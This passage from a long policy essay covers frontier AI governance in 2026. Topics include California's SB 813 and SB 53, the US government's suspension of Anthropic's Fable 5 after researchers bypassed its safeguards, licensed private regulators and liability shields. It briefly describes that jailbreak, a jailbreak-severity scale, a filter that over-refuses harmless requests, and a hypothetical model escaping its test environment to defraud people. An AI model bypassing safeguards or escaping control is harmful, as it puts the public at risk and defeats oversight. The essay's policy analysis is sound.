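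The state laws make self-governance partly enforceable. Under California's SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, but it must publish the framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore punish a company for breaking a pause commitment in its framework, but the company could avoid this by removing the commitment first.

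The European rules go further by letting the Commission demand documents from a developer, test its model and require the company to restrict or recall it. These powers also apply to companies that stay out of voluntary schemes. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but it still has to comply with the AI Act.

Regulators can use legal powers of this kind only if they find out what has happened, and the act's reporting duty is vague. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on a single definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

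None of the American statutes above requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, but the federal government stopped a release in June 2026.

### Three weeks in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems first. The White House then worked on an order about advanced models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump delayed a first version because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on June 2. Lobbyists had reportedly got the period for government testing cut from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

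The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

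Several specialists welcomed Trump's executive order on AI. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) collects reactions from the Atlantic Council. One contributor called a voluntary framework far better than broad licensing. Others pointed out that the order's scheme relied on companies' goodwill, and that officials couldn't openly share classified criteria with the developers who were supposed to meet them.

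On June 9, before the framework existed, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either model without an export licence. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

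The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were a reluctant last resort against something that could make a cyber weapon work.

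Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

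On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. The government may have forced a useful repair, or it may have made Anthropic fix something trivial so that both sides could end the dispute. Officials published no evidence of their own, so outsiders can check only Anthropic's account.

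### What the government could do, and what it lacked

No private body could have done what the Commerce Department did on June 12. An accreditor could have withdrawn a certificate, and an insurer could have cancelled a policy, but Anthropic could have kept selling Fable while it disputed the decision. On the government's account, Anthropic had already refused a request, and a voluntary scheme has no further recourse after a refusal. The government could also act whether or not Anthropic had joined a scheme.

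The effect reached other companies. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly after officials gave their approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank is strongly critical of Trump, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had made the request.

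The power had limits. Chatham House points out that export controls on a finished model don't slow the development of the next one. The controls also cut off foreign allies and their AI safety institutes, whose staff might have helped find flaws.

The government used its power with few procedural safeguards. It published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

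Its legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it applies to users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered every foreign national. In addition, Fable's customers receive only its answers, not the model itself, and export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

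Although far less is at stake, IATA gives an airline more protection because it makes its standards available in advance and can't remove an airline from its register during a dispute. A government facing a real emergency couldn't wait for a dispute to end, but it could publish its criteria beforehand, give reasons, and let a court or panel review the decision within days. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write such standards and procedures into law. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

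The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered. A developer in late 2026 could therefore be fairly sure that the government would act if it disliked a release, but had no published text to help predict what the government would dislike.

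Anthropic's response was to start writing a private standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft asks four questions:

- How far does the technique take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it make possible?
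- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone find or obtain it?

Such a scale would have been useful in June. For example, if Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing, the Amazon technique should have scored low on the first question, and officials could have run their own tests to challenge that score. But a severity scale doesn't specify who may withdraw a model, or at what score they should.

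### Speed, expertise and political deadlock

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on private standards. Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, mean voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups negotiate in open meetings, like the standards behind the internet. They call this a "second-best" approach. The ideal regulator would be expert, fast, cheap and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict and no real institution has them all. Mueller and Yoo therefore think private standards should be compared with regulation as governments actually practise it, and that it is a mistake to reject them for falling short of the ideal.

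Supporters of private governance think governments choose technical rules badly. Their main example is the Clipper Chip, an American scheme of the 1990s to give the police access to encrypted communications, which the government abandoned after a researcher found serious flaws in it. A mandatory rule binds everyone even if it is flawed, whereas several voluntary standards can compete and users can pick the best. For instance, many people once expected Bluetooth to connect household devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed.

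A government could set a safety target and let each company decide how to meet it. Mueller and Yoo argue that this works for air pollution, where a regulator can measure emissions, but that AI's risks are too varied to reduce to a few numbers. A vague target also leaves small firms guessing what would satisfy the regulator.

Speed is a large part of the argument for private substitutes. An American agency usually has to publish a draft rule, take comments and analyse the rule's effects, which can take years. But private standard-setters can be slow too. The EU delayed its high-risk rules largely because CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, hadn't finished the standards. Governments tend to write rules slowly, but they can give orders quickly, as when the Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its launch. A private body would therefore add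 most by having a detailed technical standard ready before an emergency.

Expertise is a stronger argument for private governance. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which no agency can match, and argue that the people who build these systems are the first to learn how they fail. Even the case for withdrawing Fable began with a private company's researchers. But companies can use the same knowledge to slip self-serving choices into a standard without other participants noticing. Mueller and Yoo concede this. They also concede that large companies employ full-time specialists in standards work, while civil society groups struggle to pay to take part. They reply that lobbyists dominate public rulemaking as well, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers will check one another because their interests differ. This is less reassuring for frontier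 safety, because all the developers would save money if the tests were easier.

Political deadlock makes private bodies attractive even to people who would prefer a law. Mueller and Yoo mention the second Trump administration's hostility to federal agencies as a reason to prefer arrangements that need fewer officials. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement that called on frontier developers to negotiate a joint framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing AI development. The statement presented this as a response to the speed of events, not a replacement for state, federal or international action.

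The main difficulty for Mueller and Yoo is that nobody has to adopt a voluntary standard. The market enforces a standard like Wi-Fi because a company that ignores it sells fewer laptops, whereas a company that skips an expensive safety test saves money. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards impose costs without an immediate benefit. To get companies to adopt them, they rely on lawsuits, public anger and, above all, the threat of regulation if private efforts fail.

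The threat of government regulation is weaker when the government is less willing to carry it out. The deadlock that makes private standards look attractive also makes the threat less believable, and Trump's December 2025 order weakened it further by discouraging states from regulating AI. Without a believable threat, a private AI standard could achieve as little as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have done.

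The June withdrawal revived the threat of government intervention, but in a form that does little to encourage private standards. Companies work hard on a private standard if they believe that meeting it will prevent such intervention. Anthropic had put Fable's safeguards through thousands of hours of internal and outside testing, some of it with the government, and the model was still withdrawn for almost three weeks.

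Mueller and Yoo are more persuasive about ordinary uses of AI than about frontier models. Their argument concerns thousands of firms in medicine, transport, lending and other fields, too many for any single agency to supervise closely. There are only about five frontier developers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that at that scale, a government-run assessment could be more independent than a new market of private assessors, and faster to set up.

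### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose every competent evaluator agreed that releasing a certain model would speed up medical research but raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by one in a thousand. Technical skill can't settle whether to release it, because the answer depends on how much people value the research and how much danger they are willing to accept, and many of the people in danger would never use the model.

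Hadfield and Freedman argue that private standard-setting has a democratic deficit, which is a separate problem from government's lack of technical knowledge. "A private body that sets a standard speaks for its members", they write, whereas a government can speak for the public. For this reason, they reserve four jobs for the state: making the value judgments, setting minimum requirements that bind every company, deciding who is liable for harm, and licensing the private bodies that check compliance. They also warn that voluntary schemes can reduce political support for binding rules by making the problem seem dealt with. They cite a Quinnipiac poll of more than 1,500 American adults, nearly 70% of whom said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

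Mueller and Yoo recognise that technical standards contain value judgments. Anyone who writes a benchmark for bias, for example, has to decide what level of discrimination is acceptable. They propose opening the process to more people, and they offer ICANN as evidence that a private body can last for decades while including competing interests, although critics complain that companies selling domain names have too much influence over it. Open meetings would improve a safety standard, but people who dislike the result can't vote the standards body out, and most of them will never hear of it.

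Government action can face the same objection. Under the June order, the head of an intelligence agency sets the threshold for a covered model in secret. The public elected the president who signed the order, but neither voters nor most of their representatives can judge the threshold. The objection supports decisions that a legislature has authorised and the public can read, and much of what the American government did about frontier AI in 2026 does not meet that standard.

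As a compromise, the legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and private bodies could work out how to measure it. Hadfield and Freedman favour this, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would establish licensed verifiers in federal law. But the two jobs are hard to separate completely. A verifier that requires safeguards to survive 100 hours of expert attack accepts more risk than one that requires 1,000, even if both claim to apply the same statutory standard. Somebody accountable to the public would have to review such choices.

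### When an audit should be public

AI systems have to be tested against a standard regardless of who sets it. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes and used them to propose a three-step method for deciding which tests a public body should run.

The first step in the proposed method is to ask how critical the audit is. The more it involves uncertain risks, danger to outsiders, costly checking or sensitive information, the more independence matters, so a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms, because a public agency can't examine every radio or every set of accounts. The last step is to match an auditor to each stage of the work, from designing the audit to collecting the evidence and judging it.

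Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on up to seven factors and averaged the scores. The factors include the four that make an audit critical, and also market concentration, specialised skills and public attention.

| Audit | Average score | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | Public bodies, with the plants' own staff |
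| Aircraft safety | 2.43 | Public bodies heavily involved throughout |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Private auditors |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Private auditors, whom a public body oversees |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.86 | Unsettled |

The pattern is plausible, but some of the measurements behind it are rough. Stein and colleagues estimated public attention from the number of Google News results, and the uncertainty of a risk partly from the length of the relevant technical standards. The range for AI is also so wide that AI could rank near radios or above nuclear plants. The method therefore can't determine how dangerous AI is, but it is useful once someone has chosen a particular risk.

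The risk at issue in June was that a model would help someone attack computer systems. The potential harm to outsiders is high, and so is the uncertainty, since the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from the same demonstration. Proper testing takes thousands of hours, and a successful test produces instructions for an attack. The audit is therefore clearly critical. On the second step, only a few models a year need this audit, so the number of models would not prevent public testing. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already have people who can do some of the work.

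A public body should design the hardest tests and judge the results, working with outside specialists it appoints and with help from the developer. A private auditor could still do work that doesn't require access to dangerous material, such as running a standard set of questions through the model's public interface or checking whether the company follows its own procedure for handling reported jailbreaks.

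The June order follows the first half of this advice by having the NSA run the tests and judge the results. For reasons of length, Stein and colleagues did not cover what happens after an audit, such as publication and enforcement. Their method would therefore have put the right people in charge of testing Fable, but it would not have prevented the dispute over its withdrawal.

Public testing also needs staff. Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. They scaled staffing at other agencies to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. For example, they scaled the aviation regulator's 1,800 auditing staff down to 600 to 900. The Institute for Security and Technology described the effect of a staff shortage in its critique of a plan to require CAISI to test models before release. Under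 that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with the testing.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic began asking for binding rules before it lost Fable. In its June framework for legislation (Anthropic, 2026), the company proposed that developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose the results and answer to the government. Amodei wanted the June 2 order to go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

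Amodei would model the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. Given the FAA's experience with delegating certification work to Boeing, lawmakers who copied that model would still have to decide how much a developer's own staff may certify, even though the comparison suggests strict public control.

In November 2026 Amodei gave more detail of his plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block a training run it judged too risky. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

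Unlike the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, the plan would bind Anthropic's rivals whether or not they agreed to it. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, usually by putting competitors at a disadvantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs that a large company can easily afford can ruin a small one, and a developer that helps to write a safety test will probably pass it.

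How fair the charge is depends on details that a bill would have to settle. If the duties applied only to the few developers with the strongest models, start-ups would be exempt, and the waiting period would give slower rivals time to catch up with Anthropic. If the threshold were low, or if today's leaders supplied the evaluators, Sacks would have a much stronger case. Private standards carry the same danger, because the companies could vote on the standards as well as lobby over them.

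Sacks had defended the June export controls, which let officials single out one company without publishing a rule. A statute with published criteria would make that harder.

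## Certification in exchange for a liability shield: California's SB 813

After a legislature decides how much risk is acceptable, someone has to turn that decision into tests and rules. One proposal has private firms compete to do this work. A later version also gives developers that submit to these firms' oversight a liability shield, meaning full or partial protection from lawsuits. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as an attempt at this exchange, but legislators removed the shield before the bill became law in September 2026.

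### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in AI regulation in December 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) restates the idea in more detail. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on unjustified discrimination by hiring software. Every company in the market must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulator works out the detailed requirements, checks that its clients meet them and, if the government authorises it, fines those that don't.

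Suppose two licensed regulators both keep self-driving cars below the accident limit. One sends inspectors to read the manufacturers' paperwork, and the other runs software that analyses data from the cars to detect dangerous driving before it causes a crash. If the software costs manufacturers less, its owner wins clients, and the first regulator has to improve its methods or leave the market. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into inventing better ways to regulate. They doubt that governments could do this themselves, even with good engineers on staff, because public agencies aren't designed to take financial risks.

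Competition could also reward laxity, since the cheapest regulator may be the one that checks least. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the public's goals. A regulator must show that its methods produce the required outcomes before it gets a licence. The government then audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short. That threat is credible only if clients can move to another regulator, so the government may have to cap each regulator's market share and make switching easy. Regulators would also have a reason to expose a competitor that wins business by cheating.

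These safeguards work best where failures are common enough to count. If a regulator of self-driving cars lets its standards slip, its clients will soon have more crashes. Regulators of frontier AI are harder to judge because the worst outcomes are rare. If a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and a lax one lets it rise to one in 100, the strict one has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the lax one has about a 90% chance. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean ten-year record about which kind it had licensed.

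In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI, the government would license companies that do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to see whether its safeguards fail. Experts would decide whether a company's methods justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make biological weapons, and would refine their criteria as knowledge improved. This is sensible and doesn't rely on counting disasters, but the licence would depend on experts' opinion of a method rather than a measured outcome. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the government would also need experts of its own.

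Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition between regulators may fail if there are only two or three companies to regulate. If three regulators shared the five or so frontier developers, a regulator that lost one client could lose half its business or more. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies and Boeing as examples of what happens when governments neglect to oversee private checkers, and they say their model cannot create the political will for that oversight.

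### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but makes the market voluntary. Since developers could simply stay out, he offers them protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful acts, such as carelessness, that injure people or damage property. The scheme has these steps:

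1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer can apply to one of these bodies for a certificate that it meets the body's published safety and security standards.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year.
4. While it holds the certificate, the developer is safe from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
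5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The private body can also withdraw it for breaches of the standards.
6. The commission periodically audits and relicenses each private body, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring breaches.

If a criminal used a certified model to write software that empties people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model instead escaped from the developer's own test environment and defrauded people, those victims could still sue the developer.

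Summarising the scheme in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball describes a broader shield. A certificate protects developers from "all tort liability in that state", with the same exceptions for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour. Victims of the escaped model would then have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. The paper's narrower shield is easier to defend, because a developer has far more control over its own tests than over its customers.

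Ball justifies the protection by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity networks. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because phone companies don't listen to calls, whereas AI developers already screen requests for signs of misuse. But Ball also points out that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated, which supports exchanging protection for serious duties.

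The government does less in Ball's scheme than in Hadfield and Clark's, because it doesn't set outcomes at the start. The private bodies write the standards, while the commission mainly judges their technical competence and has no broad power to make rules. Ball suggests lawmakers could set targets later, once they have data on real harms. Until then, private bodies would decide how much risk was acceptable, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark set out to avoid.

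Ball's safeguard against a race to laxity relies on developers' self-interest. When a private certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their liability shields. In the newsletter's example, two developers use the same lax certifier, which secretly lets one of them skip an expensive defence against a well-known attack. An attacker then steals data from hundreds of millions of users. An investigation exposes the arrangement, the certifier loses its licence, and both developers lose their shields. The innocent developer can find another certifier, but the guilty one may struggle to. Developers who foresee this should avoid certifiers with bad reputations.

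Taking the shield away from a lenient certifier's clients is a clever use of it, because it makes choosing such a certifier risky. But it works only if somebody discovers the leniency. It also punishes companies that did nothing wrong, so a commission might hesitate to do it, especially if most of the leading developers had chosen the same certifier. Removing the shield for the future doesn't necessarily compensate anyone for the harm that exposed the problem.

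### SB 813 with the shield

State senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 in 2025. In his office's press release, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, he described it as a "third-way" model in which independent experts would devise safety standards. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the group that proposes and promotes a bill. Ball was a fellow there at the time, although he says he had no role in drafting or promoting any legislation.

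The March 26, 2025 version of SB 813 required the state's attorney general to designate at least one private "multistakeholder regulatory organization" to certify AI models and applications. Certification offered far more protection than Ball's paper had proposed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), explains that a defendant could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the product was certified when the injury happened. This defense covered accidents as well as misuse, and was available to companies that deployed the product as well as its developer. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

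The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The certifier might lose its designation, but that would not help the family.

The bill also gave the attorney general little control over the certifiers. An applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry and report the result. The attorney general could reject an applicant's plan but not modify it. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. If that was right, the state would have had few alternatives had Fathom turned out to be a poor certifier.

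A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought its approach could adapt faster than an ordinary agency. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was also favourable, though it warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

SB 813 drew opposition from consumer groups, lawyers and the AI industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with a good standard, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of a bad one. A coalition of consumer and children's groups objected to giving public authority to private bodies and wanted the state to regulate AI directly, as it does other dangerous products.

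The industry's opposition is more surprising, because the bill offered companies near-total immunity and required nothing of those that chose not to take part. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies and complained that the bill kept industry out of the new ones. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise. Companies may also have expected customers and courts to start treating a voluntary certificate as compulsory.

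The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29, after McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a "rebuttable presumption". The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that courts would presume the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. The new version no longer protected companies that only deployed the product. An injured person normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have changed few outcomes. The appropriations committee then held the bill, as The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* reports, and it made no further progress that year.

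### What a shield does to precautions

Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $10 million and reduce the expected harm to other people by $30 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will take the precaution, because doing so saves it $30 million in expected damages. A developer with a complete liability shield would save nothing in damages, so it will take the precaution only if its certifier requires it or it has another motive, such as its reputation.

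The outcome therefore depends on whether the certifier has thought of the precaution. The developer knows its own model best but no longer has a financial reason to look for dangers that aren't on the certifier's list. The Judiciary Committee's analysis makes this argument and adds that a company deploying a certified product might avoid investigating it. Under the original bill, such a company could lose its immunity only through intentional misconduct, so learning about a danger could put that immunity at risk.

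Ball's exceptions would deal with the worst cases but not this one. Failing to spend $10 million to prevent $30 million of harm is a textbook example of ordinary negligence, which his shield covers.

Ball replies that real liability is nothing like the full liability in the example. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts produce few precedents to guide developers. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would decide what counts as reasonable care, and they have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches the victims. Ball also argues in the newsletter that liability can discourage openness. A developer that discloses an obscure danger it has discovered makes that danger "reasonably foreseeable", which helps anyone who later sues.

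These problems can make the precaution unprofitable even without a shield. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes, the precaution saves it $6 million but costs $10 million. To break even, it must expect to pay for at least a third of the harm. Very large disasters raise a further problem. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $30 billion disaster also amounts to $30 million in expected harm, but a developer that could pay no more than $5 billion would be judgment-proof against the rest, so removing that chance would save it only $5 million in expected damages.

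The best argument for the trade is that a certifier can act before a disaster or a verdict. It can inspect the developer's tests, ask about dangers unknown outside the company, and demand the $10 million precaution. If liability wasn't going to produce that precaution, the public loses little by granting the shield and gains a lot from the certifier's work.

But it supports certification more than it supports the shield, and it creates a problem for a voluntary scheme. A developer will join only if the certificate is worth more than the cost of meeting the certifier's demands. A developer that expects to pay $6 million in damages, and gets no other benefit from the certificate, won't join a scheme that makes it spend $10 million. The weaker liability is, the less a certifier can demand in return for removing it. Hadfield and Clark's version doesn't have this limit because companies can't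 opt out.

Ball could answer that companies fear lawsuits more than the average payout would suggest. A small chance of a ruinous verdict can worry investors without helping engineers decide which safeguards to build. Replacing the threat of lawsuits with clear requirements might then benefit both developers and the public. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on how much developers would give up for the protection. The industry opposed SB 813 even in its most generous form, which suggests that developers may value the protection less than Ball expects.

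One of Ball's options is a partial shield that would protect developers fully only in smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. In larger incidents, they would have a rebuttable presumption or no protection. This would preserve their incentive to look for unknown catastrophic dangers, although developers are also least likely to be able to pay for catastrophic harm.

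### How the bill passed without it

When McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026, the certifiers became independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a new state commission would designate. The bill summary in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered immunity, now complained that it lacked "clear incentives".

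The Senate passed the bill 31–7. By June, it called for a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for developers that wanted to show they had gone further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) shows that several AI safety groups now backed the bill, and that the Consumer Attorneys and the consumer coalition were no longer among the registered opponents. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could understand AI in every industry from healthcare to transport, and TechNet warned of conflicting standards in different states.

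At that committee's July hearing, McNerney agreed to a clause on lawsuits that remained in the final law. The table shows how the legal benefit shrank.

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What certification or an audit does in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's paper, 2025 | A commission | Blocks tort claims over users' misuse, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
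| SB 813, March 2025 | The attorney general | Blocks claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| SB 813, January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing listed |
| SB 813, as enacted | The Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

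The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes without opposition. Newsom signed it on September 9. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more modest than any earlier version. It omits the commission and the two sets of standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The bill does not require developers to hire an IVO.

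In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this, and the Illinois Supreme Court treated hospital accreditation standards similarly in 1965. The rule leaves the incentive to take the $10 million precaution almost intact, because a developer can still lose in court after passing an audit. But it also gives developers little reason to volunteer for one. Connecticut has tried a legal benefit between this rule and the shield SB 813 began with.

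Under the final law, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The fee must be a reasonable market rate and can't depend on the result, but the law doesn't include the random assignment or repeat checks that worked in Gujarat. The agency can remove an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity, but this law gives it no power to punish a developer that fails an audit.

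The public may not hear of the failure. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance changes, but the law doesn't require it to publish audit results.

The audits may also be narrow. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the most relevant state law is SB 53, so an IVO might confirm that a company followed its own safety framework without judging whether the framework was good enough.

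SB 813 could still become important if another law made audits compulsory. The Assembly committee lists several California bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including SB 53, which in an early version would have required annual audits. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing hardly existed as a profession and lacked common standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws should weaken that objection.

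### Whether AI is ready for private governance

The policy researcher Anton Leicht published the essay in The Dispatch in July 2025, when the liability shield was still the bill's main appeal. Leicht accepts that private governance can work for most technologies, because a company that knows a reckless product could cost it a fortune in court has good reason to be careful, even though the penalty would come later.

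Leicht thinks frontier AI is different because its developers believe they are about to transform the world, and a lawsuit years later may seem trivial by comparison. One or two mistakes could also do enormous harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, so society can't rely on punishing developers afterwards. Somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous release, and a private certifier doesn't have that authority.

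Leicht's claim about developers' motives may be too strong. Anthropic, for example, has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and prospective shareholders care about ruinous lawsuits. But if Leicht is right, a developer that doesn't fear losing its protection from lawsuits wouldn't fear being sued in the first place. The argument would then count against ordinary liability as much as against the shield, and would support binding rules instead.

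Leicht also describes private governance as acting mostly after the fact, which understates the certifier's ability to demand precautions in advance. But a developer could refuse those precautions, give up its liability shield, and release the model anyway.

Leicht also argues that a state relying on this trade has a reason not to improve its liability law, because the trade attracts developers only while that law remains frightening and unpredictable. Officials who leave the details to private bodies may also lose touch with the technology and then lack the knowledge to act in an emergency. Leicht would allow private governance only alongside a serious effort to build up the government's own expertise.

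SB 813 will require a little of that effort, because the Government Operations Agency can't choose competent evaluators without people who understand their methods. The law appropriates no money to pay these people.

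## Licensed verifiers in statute: Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act

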